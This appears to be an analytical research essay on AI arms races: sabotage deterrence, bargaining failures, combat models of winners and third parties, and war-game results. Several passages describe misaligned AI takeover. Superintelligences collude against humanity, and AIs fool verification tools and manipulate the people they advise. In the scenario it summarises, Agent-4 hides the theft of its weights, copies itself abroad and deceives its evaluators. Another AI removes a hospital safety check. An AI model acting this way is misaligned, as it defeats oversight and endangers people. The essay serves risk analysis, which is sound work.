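| Premise | Delaney's estimate | Some reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China will expect to lose almost all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | about 70% | Nuclear weapons may still protect China, and its leaders may not expect superintelligence |
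| China will then delay the American programme by at least six months through sabotage | about 60% | It may fear retaliation, expect to catch up, or never see a clear line that the United States has crossed |
| The United States will then back down rather than risk a world war | about 60% | It may think China is bluffing, or continue in hardened data centres |

Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent. The estimates are one analyst's judgments, and small changes to them have a large effect. Raising all three by ten percentage points would give 39 percent, and lowering them by ten would give 15 percent. The 25 percent is the chance that these threats and attacks slow AI development by at least six months, not the chance that they prevent a singleton.

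Delaney collected these objections from several critics. He does not endorse them all, and he answers some. Sabotage could deter the United States even without a clear red line, much as Russia limits its flights near NATO countries without knowing exactly what would get an aircraft shot down. China could also start with small attacks and escalate, which would show it was serious while leaving time to negotiate.

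Governments seem to consider such attacks against powerful rivals more often than they carry them out. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq could do little in return. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do so. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They add that this could change if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way, noting that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis rather than accept a shift in power.

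The scheme also needs AI projects to be vulnerable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that their security has to be good enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for other governments to see what is going on and interfere. That range is narrow, and staying within it conflicts with hardening data centres against attack.

Sabotage is most useful before anyone has superintelligence, and even then it might gain only the one to five years that the strike model suggests. An attempt to prevent an AI war could also start one if either government misjudged the other's willingness to retaliate.

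### Why rivals might fail to make a deal

In 1995 Fearon asked why rational governments fight, when both could avoid the losses of a war by agreeing beforehand to roughly the division it would produce. Suppose two equally strong sides are competing for 100 units of compute, and a war would destroy 20 of them. Each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, so each can expect 40 on average from fighting. Both would be better off with any division that gave each of them more than 40.

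The stronger side can demand more, but a deal is still possible. If it has an 80 percent chance of winning, fighting is worth 64 units to it and 16 to its opponent. Both sides would do better with a deal that gives the stronger side between 64 and 84 units.

A settlement can fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose there are 100 units of compute and war would destroy a fifth of them, leaving 80 for the winner. If each side believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 56 units from fighting, and no division of the 100 units can give both sides that much. With losses of that size, no deal is possible if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125 percent.

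The more a war would destroy, the more room for a deal. If it would destroy more than half of the compute, some division of it would leave both sides better off than fighting, even if each were certain of winning. A losing side that can credibly threaten to wreck its data centres may therefore get better terms than one whose enemy expects to capture them intact. A cyberwar that leaves the hardware undamaged is the hardest kind of war to avoid through a deal, because it destroys so little.

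The sides in a conflict over AI are likely to disagree about how strong each one is. Satellites can count tanks and measure data centres, but Delaney notes in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that they can't show what algorithms are running inside. Goldstein adds that a model's test score is a poor guide to its chance of winning a war. Nobody has fought an AI before, and many people might assume that it could only ever be an obedient tool. Each side would also have reasons to bluff. If one side tried to prove its strength by revealing a flaw it had found in the other's software, the other could fix the flaw.

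AI might make some of these problems easier to solve. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could help monitor agreements and might be less prone to the emotions and misjudgments that have led people into war. But the sides would need to trust the AI's assessments, and each would probably rely on its own AI.

### How a shift in power can destroy a deal

Two sides that agree about their current strength may still be unable to make a deal if one of them will soon be much stronger. Suppose countries A and B are competing for machines that will produce 100 units a year for ten years, and a war at any point would destroy a fifth of all later output. A has a 60 percent chance of winning now, so if it fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 480 units.

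B is about to finish a much better AI, which will cut A's chance of winning to 10 percent next year and keep it there. B could then expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 900 = 648 units from a war, so it would not accept less than 648 of the 900 units still to come. That leaves at most 252 for A. Even if B gave A all 100 units in the first year, A could get no more than 352 by waiting, which is less than it can expect from attacking now.

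| A's chance of winning next year | What B could then expect from a war | The most A can get by waiting | What A can expect from attacking now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 324 | 676 | 480 |
| 30% | 504 | 496 | 480 |
| 10% | 648 | 352 | 480 |

Both countries would prefer a deal in the last row too. B expects only 320 units from a war this year, so it would promise A 500 over the ten years and keep the other 500. But A knows that nothing would stop B from breaking the promise next year. A small shift avoids this problem because B can still offer A enough to make waiting worthwhile. Goldstein draws on later work by Fearon, which found that governments can often avoid war by bargaining when a shift is gradual, while sudden shifts are more dangerous.

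Countries usually keep agreements partly because others would punish cheating, for example by refusing to trade. Delaney argues that a decisive strategic advantage removes this check. He thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would have a more than 50 percent chance of gaining such an advantage. A reader who had studied the question put the chance below 10 percent, mainly because a second strike is hard to prevent. If that reader is right, B's promise is easier to believe, since A would still have nuclear weapons next year.

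Compute is also hard to divide in a settlement, because dividing it changes who is stronger. Fearon's example is the Golan Heights, high ground that would help whoever held it in the next war. If a losing country handed over a third of its data centres in exchange for peace, the winner could use them to demand the rest. The losing country might safely offer money, food or political concessions instead, because these add less to the winner's ability to fight.

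One remedy is to slow the shift. Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI systems improve and stopping them from improving one another. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) considers having each state promise to hold back as long as the other does. It finds that states would be better off cooperating than racing, but that no realistic promise would be strong enough if a state thought its survival was at stake.

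Governments could make cheating easier to detect. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, proposes in the Perry World House volume that governments account for how large data centres use their computing power, leaving little "dark compute" for secret projects. A country that withdrew from the agreement might lose access to new chips or have its existing ones turned off remotely. These measures would work much better before a war than after it, when one side might control both the inspectors and most of the chips.

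The promise could also be built into the AI. Delaney suggests training a superintelligence to refuse to help its own country overthrow foreign governments, and to block attempts to build a successor without that rule. Rivals would have to check that the training had worked, and the country might not want to limit itself this way. Patell and Guest conclude that reassurance would be difficult if rivals were sure the United States would get a decisive advantage and abuse it, but could work well if they were only worried about this. Since most governments are unsure about both, modest measures might be enough to stop them from attacking first.

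### Could people and AIs trust each other?

People face the same problem with a misaligned AI that A faces with B. The AI would probably become stronger over time, so a bargain it accepted today might not last. Goldstein points out that the two sides would also be bargaining over things that are unusually hard to divide. An AI that agreed to an off switch would weaken itself, and people who let the AI improve itself would make it stronger.

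*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models the conflict as a game in which people either trust an AI or try to shut it down, and the AI either cooperates or fights. If the AI would gain by fighting people who trust it, the only stable outcome is that people try to shut it down and it fights back. If it would gain more by cooperating, peace is possible. But the more it expects people to shut it down, the more attractive fighting becomes, so fear could cause a war even if both sides would prefer peace.

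This simple model treats people as a single player, but in practice some might want to trust the AI and others to destroy it. Goldstein hopes that giving AIs property rights and letting them trade with people would make peace more valuable to the AIs. That could help with the AIs he has in mind, which have roughly human ability. He accepts that a far stronger AI would no more need to bargain with people than people need to bargain with ants.

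### Who would be included in the deal?

A deal that ends an AI war might still be a disaster for people. Lukas Finnveden argued in the discussion of Kokotajlo's reply to Buterin that several misaligned superintelligences would probably work together to overthrow humanity and then "divide the spoils". No single AI would rule, so there might be no singleton, but people would have no more say than under one. The AIs would have the same reason to settle as two governments, since they would keep the resources they would otherwise use to fight each other.

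Another commenter, GideonF, thought one of the AIs might do better by siding with people. If three AIs shared everything equally, each would get a third. Suppose instead that people offered one of them 80 percent of everything to defeat the other two. If the war destroyed nothing, the AI would gain from accepting with a chance of winning above about 42 percent. If the war destroyed a fifth of the resources, it would need a chance above about 52 percent. If it won, people would keep a fifth of whatever was left instead of getting nothing.

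Thane Ruthenis objected that people could not enforce such a bargain with a superintelligence, which would betray them once it no longer needed their help. If they asked it for tools to check its intentions, it would build tools that fooled them. Even a mathematical proof would not help if the AI could find an error in the software that checks proofs or predict how people would misunderstand the result.

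Finnveden agreed that the AIs' deal with one another was not certain, but he doubted that humanity would credibly offer an AI a large share of the future. The AI would also have to trust people, who might plan to switch it off once its rivals were gone. The AI might find one government easier to deal with than humanity as a whole. Rendall and colleagues cite the suggestion that an AI could send copies of itself to states with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. A state that accepted would be gambling that the AI would find it more useful than the people the state had helped to defeat.

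The AIs might also struggle to trust one another. If one expected to improve faster than the rest, the others would have the same reason to attack it early that A had to attack B. Goldstein suggests building AIs with varied designs to make it harder for them to coordinate. He borrows Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who can hold off a crowd of 20 if its members can't agree to rush him together. But AIs that couldn't coordinate might fight each other instead, in a war that harmed people even if none of the AIs wanted to.

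Ruthenis's objection is strongest when the AI is far more capable than people and already has everything it needs. An AI that still relied on people for electricity or chips would have a reason to keep its promise as long as they could cut off the supply. But if it planned to cheat, it would use that time to build robots to replace the people it relied on.

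## Which assumptions change the answer?

Bargains with an AI are safest while it still needs people, and the other ways of preventing a single winner also depend on conditions that might not hold. Adding a third party that has 50 units and stays out of the war between the sides with 100 and 80 units shows how much these conditions matter. The numbers are only illustrative.

### A third party with 50 units

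Without salvage, the winner has 60 units left if the fighting follows Lanchester's square law and 20 if it follows the linear law. If the winner salvages half of the loser's original 80 units, those totals rise to 100 and 60.

Under the linear law, whether the winner or the third party is stronger after the war depends on how much the winner salvages. A winner with 20 units would lose to the third party, but a winner with 60 would beat it. The two are equal if the winner salvages 37.5 percent of the loser's pre-war strength, because that adds 30 units to its 20. The loser therefore needs to deny the winner only a little over 62.5 percent of that pre-war strength, including what the fighting has already destroyed, to keep the winner weaker than the third party.

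Under the square law, the winner is stronger than the third party even if it salvages nothing. Denial only reduces its margin, from 50 units to 10. With the smaller margin, the winner would still lose much more of its strength in a second war. A winner with 100 units would beat the third party and have about 87 left, while a winner with 60 would have about 33.

This contrast comes partly from giving the third party 50 units. Denial can change who is stronger only if the third party's strength lies between what the winner has with no salvage and what it has with full salvage. That range is 60 to 140 units under the square law and 20 to 100 under the linear law. The bystander in the earlier examples has 70 units, which is within both ranges, so denial could help it under either law. Denial alone would not save a bystander with 15 units, which is below both ranges.

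The third party can also overtake the winner by growing. If the winner doesn't grow and the third party doubles its strength every nine months, it overtakes a winner with 60 units in about 2.4 months and a winner with 100 units in nine months. Denying the winner salvage and delaying its growth therefore work well together, because a winner with less salvage doesn't have to be delayed for as long.

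A winner that understood this would attack at once. Under the square law, its 60 units would beat the third party's 50 with about 33 left. Three months later, the third party would have 63 units and would beat the winner's 60 with about 19 left. The third party must survive those first months, and defence can help it do so. To hold off 60 units, its 50 must each be 1.44 times as effective as the winner's. To hold off 100, they must each be four times as effective.

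| Law | Salvage | Winner's strength | Effectiveness the third party needs for a draw | When it overtakes a winner that stands still | If there is no third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | None | 60 | 1.44 times the winner's | 2.4 months | Winner unopposed |
| Square | Half | 100 | 4 times | 9 months | Winner unopposed |
| Linear | None | 20 | 0.4 times | Already ahead | Winner unopposed |
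| Linear | Half | 60 | 1.2 times | 2.4 months | Winner unopposed |

### If nobody else is left

Without a third party, a winner with 20 units is as safe from attack as one with 100. Denial still leaves the winner with less, but it can make up the difference. If it doubles its units every nine months, it needs about 14 months to grow from 20 to 60, and less than seven more to reach 100. Wrecking the fabs might delay full control by a few years, but nobody would be there to stop the winner from gaining it.

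Survivors from the losing side might take the third party's place. If they hid 5 units and doubled them every nine months, they would match a winner that stayed at 60 units after 32 months and one that stayed at 100 after 39. The longest delay the strike model gives for an attack in the last year before superintelligence is 36 months, so in this example denial would determine whether the survivors caught up in time. But they would have to buy chips and build data centres for nearly three years without the winner finding them. A defeated country would struggle to do that, particularly if the winner had occupied it.

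### How fast AI improves

The example assumes everyone's AI is equally good. A third party is more likely to be a little behind, and how much that weakens it depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose its AI is three months behind the winner's, and an AI that is twice as good gets twice as much out of each chip. The third party's 50 units are then worth about 40 of the winner's if AI doubles in quality every nine months, but only about six if it doubles every month.

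The third party would still beat a winner with 20 units at the slower pace, but at the faster pace it would lose to that winner even if the loser had destroyed all its own hardware. An intelligence explosion can therefore make denial useless to a third party that would otherwise benefit from it.

Denial can become more valuable in a fast intelligence explosion if the remaining rivals have equally good AI. Their relative strength then depends on hardware, and fabs can't replace lost chips in the few weeks that matter. Two states with similar models might be in this position. People facing a victorious misaligned AI probably wouldn't be in it, because their own AI would be older or they might not trust it enough to use it.

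Delay helps more when AI improves slowly, whether the war is between states, between misaligned AIs, or between a misaligned AI and a loyal one. A third party has time to copy the winner's methods, and wrecked data centres take longer to become a small share of the total. Slow progress also gives governments time to install defences. If progress is fast, they have to rely on defences already working, such as networks they can disconnect and software that differs between sites.

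The speed of progress also matters in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario about several companies racing to build superhuman AI. The project expects events to go much the same way in 2030 or 2035 as in 2027 if AI improves as quickly. OpenBrain, the leading American company, starts with two domestic rivals only a month behind. The best Chinese company is more than six months behind, which the scenario treats as an enormous gap.

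The Chinese company closes the gap within months by stealing two of OpenBrain's models. The second, Agent-4, is misaligned and lets the thieves in to gain an ally and more compute. American intelligence soon finds that China has moved ahead. A lead of months may therefore disappear much faster than the third party's own research would suggest, but catching up by theft can put a misaligned AI inside the third party's data centres.

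### Whether the winner needs people

A winner's strength also depends on how much of its hardware it can keep running. Suppose a misaligned AI has won under the square law and salvaged half of the loser's hardware, which gives it 100 units. If power workers and foreign suppliers keep only half of those units running, the AI has 50 in use and is no stronger than the third party. This weakens the AI as much as destroying the other 50 units would, but leaves the chips intact for people to use later.

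People disagree about how long an AI's dependence on human workers would hold it back. Power grids need constant attention, and many would probably fail within days if the people running them died or fled. An AI that killed its workers too early could lose most of its chips even if no enemy attacked it. To be safe, it would first have to automate mining, transport, repairs and chipmaking. That could take years even for a very capable AI, unless it invented something that made long supply lines unnecessary.

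The opposing argument is that an AI could start again from very little. A few chips powered by solar panels could control two simple robots, which could collect more chips and panels from houses and abandoned data centres. Solar panels can last 30 years, and an AI would take good care of chips it couldn't replace. It could also make new chips using machines that draw circuits with a beam of electrons. These are far easier to build than ASML's EUV machines, but so slow that no company could compete by using them. An AI with no competitors could make up for their slowness by building millions of them.

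Neither argument implies that the AI would never become self-sufficient. Going from two robots to a million takes 19 doublings, which is less than five years if the robots double their numbers every three months and 19 years if they double them every year. The AI could wait even 19 years if nobody were left to oppose it, but that would probably be far too slow if a third party were growing in the meantime.

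Withholding labour is most useful when a misaligned AI has won, whether against other misaligned AIs or a loyal one. It gives people some power over the winner even if they have no good AI. But it works only if enough people refuse to work, and the AI can threaten or pay them one at a time. A victorious state has workers who may be glad it won, so its enemies would have to withhold foreign parts and materials instead. Cheap, capable robots would weaken both methods, though a state or AI with plenty of robots might still lack materials from abroad.

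Destroying data centres makes these supply lines more important. When the world's compute is doubling every nine months, a month's new chips add about 8 percent to the total. If a war destroys 90 percent of the existing chips and the fabs keep working, a month's output adds about 80 percent to what is left. In one role-playing exercise about an AI race, missile strikes on data centres made Taiwan much more important for this reason. Whoever controls the fabs after such a war could overtake everyone else within months. A loser that wrecks its data centres may therefore help the winner if the winner holds the fabs.

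### How much warning there is

The time between the first clear sign of danger and the war determines which measures a side can still use. It can erase an encryption key in seconds and set off charges it installed earlier within minutes. Moving chips out of the enemy's reach takes weeks or months, and putting data centres underground or installing filters in millions of buildings takes years. Short warning therefore hurts defence most. Denial can still work if a side prepared for it in peacetime, but attacking fabs to delay a rival achieves little at the last minute.

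States can often see one another preparing for war. Satellites can show troops and construction sites, and training a leading AI model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that states could lose this visibility, which threats of sabotage depend on. If a new method let a country train a dangerous AI on far fewer chips, other governments might not find out until the attack. The same paper rates the risk of war as high both in a world that relies on threats of sabotage and in one where the United States races for control of AI.

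A long warning does not make every defence work either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because some weapons, especially biological ones, look much easier to build than to defend against. Extra years would help a state harden its data centres but might not be enough to protect its population from a misaligned AI that could design new germs.

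People may get no warning if the AI that is supposed to watch for intruders is itself planning to escape. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 does much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity work. It covers up the theft of its own weights, and no one in the United States notices. Before it is shut down in China, it sends copies of itself to crypto-mining sites and small cloud companies around the world, so bombing the largest data centres at that point would not remove it.

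The same scenario includes a warning that people do notice. A different company's AI removes a safety check from hospital software, although it knows the risk, and four patients die. Congress then provides $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. The company raises the share of its compute used for safety from 4 to 9 percent, but the race continues. Real governments might do more or less, but the example shows why an early warning helps only if people use it to prepare, and competition gives them a reason not to slow down.

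A war between misaligned AIs might begin with even less notice, since neither side would have a reason to tell people about it. If a loyal AI exists, it may be the best source of warning, because it can inspect other AIs much faster than people can.

### Whether any surviving AI is loyal to people

The example so far assumes that the winner is dangerous and that the third party can keep it in check. If the winner's AI is loyal to people and the third party is misaligned, people would want the winner to prevail. Under the linear law, the winner has 20 units and the third party has 50. The winner must salvage more than 37.5 percent of the loser's hardware to be stronger, so the loser could doom everyone by destroying that hardware.

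A reversible lock can avoid this problem only if the people who get its key can tell which AI deserves the hardware, and that may be very difficult to judge.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the US government has Agent-4 and its more trustworthy rival, Elara-3, test each other. Over a week they run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 is more capable, has altered its own records, and points out everything suspicious Elara-3 has done. Human scientists can't tell from the results whether Agent-4 is misaligned. The president decides to shut Agent-4 down and keep Elara-3 running under strict controls.

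Chinese experts, advised by an AI that has secretly sided with Agent-4, lean toward thinking Agent-4 is the more trustworthy of the two. Agent-4 then publishes its weights and contacts the leaders of several dozen countries. It tells them the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and offers to help them keep up. A country that accepts may still look like an independent third party, but its data centres are running Agent-4. In the numerical example, if the AI of a winner with 20 units was also running on the third party's 50, the winner would really have 70.

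Counting countries, companies or AIs can give a misleading idea of how many independent opponents remain. Imagine that five developers each have a 20 percent chance of building a loyal AI. If their chances are independent, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If they all use the same methods and either all succeed or all fail, the chance is only 20 percent. Adding developers helps much more if they train their AIs in different ways.

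*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes the hope that a loyal AI could protect humanity even in a devastating war by copying people's minds onto a computer and keeping them there until the fighting ended. The post questions this because it assumes that the AI is perfectly aligned and that none of the AIs it creates will go rogue. The loyal AI would also have to keep some hardware safe throughout the war, so hardening and hiding a few sites might matter more than preventing the enemy's victory.

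| Measure | States with obedient AI | Misaligned AIs against each other | Loyal AI against a misaligned one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | Keeps states independent if they build it in time | Protects people only if they control some of it | Works best if the loyal AI is close behind or ahead |
| Salvage denial | Helps if a bystander can then match the winner | Helps if people or a loyal AI can then resist | Helps if the misaligned side is winning, but can hurt if the loyal side needs the hardware |
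| Delay | Helps if other states keep growing | Helps mainly while the winner needs human workers | Helps if it slows the misaligned side more |

The table leaves out the possibility that obedient AI serves a government that its own people fear. Those people might prefer that a foreign state stay strong enough to oppose their government, while the government's supporters would want it to capture everything it could.

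### What strategic games show

No one has fought an AI war on this scale, so researchers have used role-playing games to explore how one might develop. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments, such as those of the United States and China, and as AI developers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, competing to build advanced AI. Its facilitators have drawn lessons from 43 games over four years, almost 200 hours of play. Those lessons come from the facilitators' experience of running the game, so they are better evidence of what players tend to try than of how often one side would win a real war.

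The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* drew on about 25 games of a different kind. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a version that begins in January 2028, when an American company has built an AI that can work like a remote employee. Players take the roles of the US government, the company's leaders and safety team, China, the public and the AIs. Each turn lasts about half an hour and covers one to three months. A facilitator plays the rest of the world and decides whether disputed actions succeed, rolling dice if the result is uncertain.

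There appears to be no published count of how these games ended, but players have described several. In one, the US government was more competent and more worried about AI than the players expected it to be in reality. It led an international pause, and people won easily. In another, the competent and worried government was China's, and the AIs won easily. China had less compute and influence than the United States, and it had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and unwilling to compromise. The game also began only about nine months before superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who took part, thought China could have played more boldly.

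A victory for the AIs in such a game does not mean that a single AI rules. In this game, the AIs gained much of their power by advising people, not by fighting. Every important person had an AI adviser, and the AIs used disagreements between people to advance their own goals. An AI that took control this way would not need to salvage anything, because nothing would have been destroyed. Denial would help only if people recognised what was happening while they could still act.

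In two other games, AIs slowed down for reasons that a simple model of a race leaves out. In one, the misaligned AIs refused to build a superintelligence because they doubted they could control it. In the other, the American AI stopped improving itself until people it trusted were in charge of its company, though it was willing to sabotage China's progress in the meantime.

Power was also very concentrated in the game that China lost. Although the game included thousands or millions of AIs with different goals, the five largest groups held roughly 90 percent of the compute, money and access to powerful people. The largest started with about 20 percent of all AIs and at one point had slightly more than half. Many small AIs can warn people or cause trouble, but they can't act as a third party that resists the winner unless they can combine their strength.

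RAND has run games about a narrower question. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which players act as senior US officials who have to recommend a response to the president. This can show how officials might argue in a crisis, but the exercise isn't about playing a war through to the end.

The game designers' choices strongly affect who wins. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI in a game that took its pace of progress from *AI 2027*. Dice determined his AI's values, and his roll produced an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. A different roll or a slower pace, neither of which depended on how well anyone played, could have changed the whole game.

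The facilitator's judgment matters as much. Suppose a takeover needs three risky actions to succeed. If the facilitator gives each a 50 percent chance, the takeover works about one time in eight. At 80 percent each, it works about half the time. A full count of results would still depend on these judgments, and it would also be subject to chance. If 10 of 25 games ended with one side in control, the true rate in the game could plausibly be anywhere from about 21 to 61 percent, and the real-world rate could fall outside that range.

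It is also unclear whether the games make AI too weak or too strong. Adler points out that a real superintelligence would make better plans than he could, which suggests that human players make it too weak. But one player in the game that China lost doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the games. A facilitator who has to judge a complicated plan in a few minutes may also let it succeed too easily.
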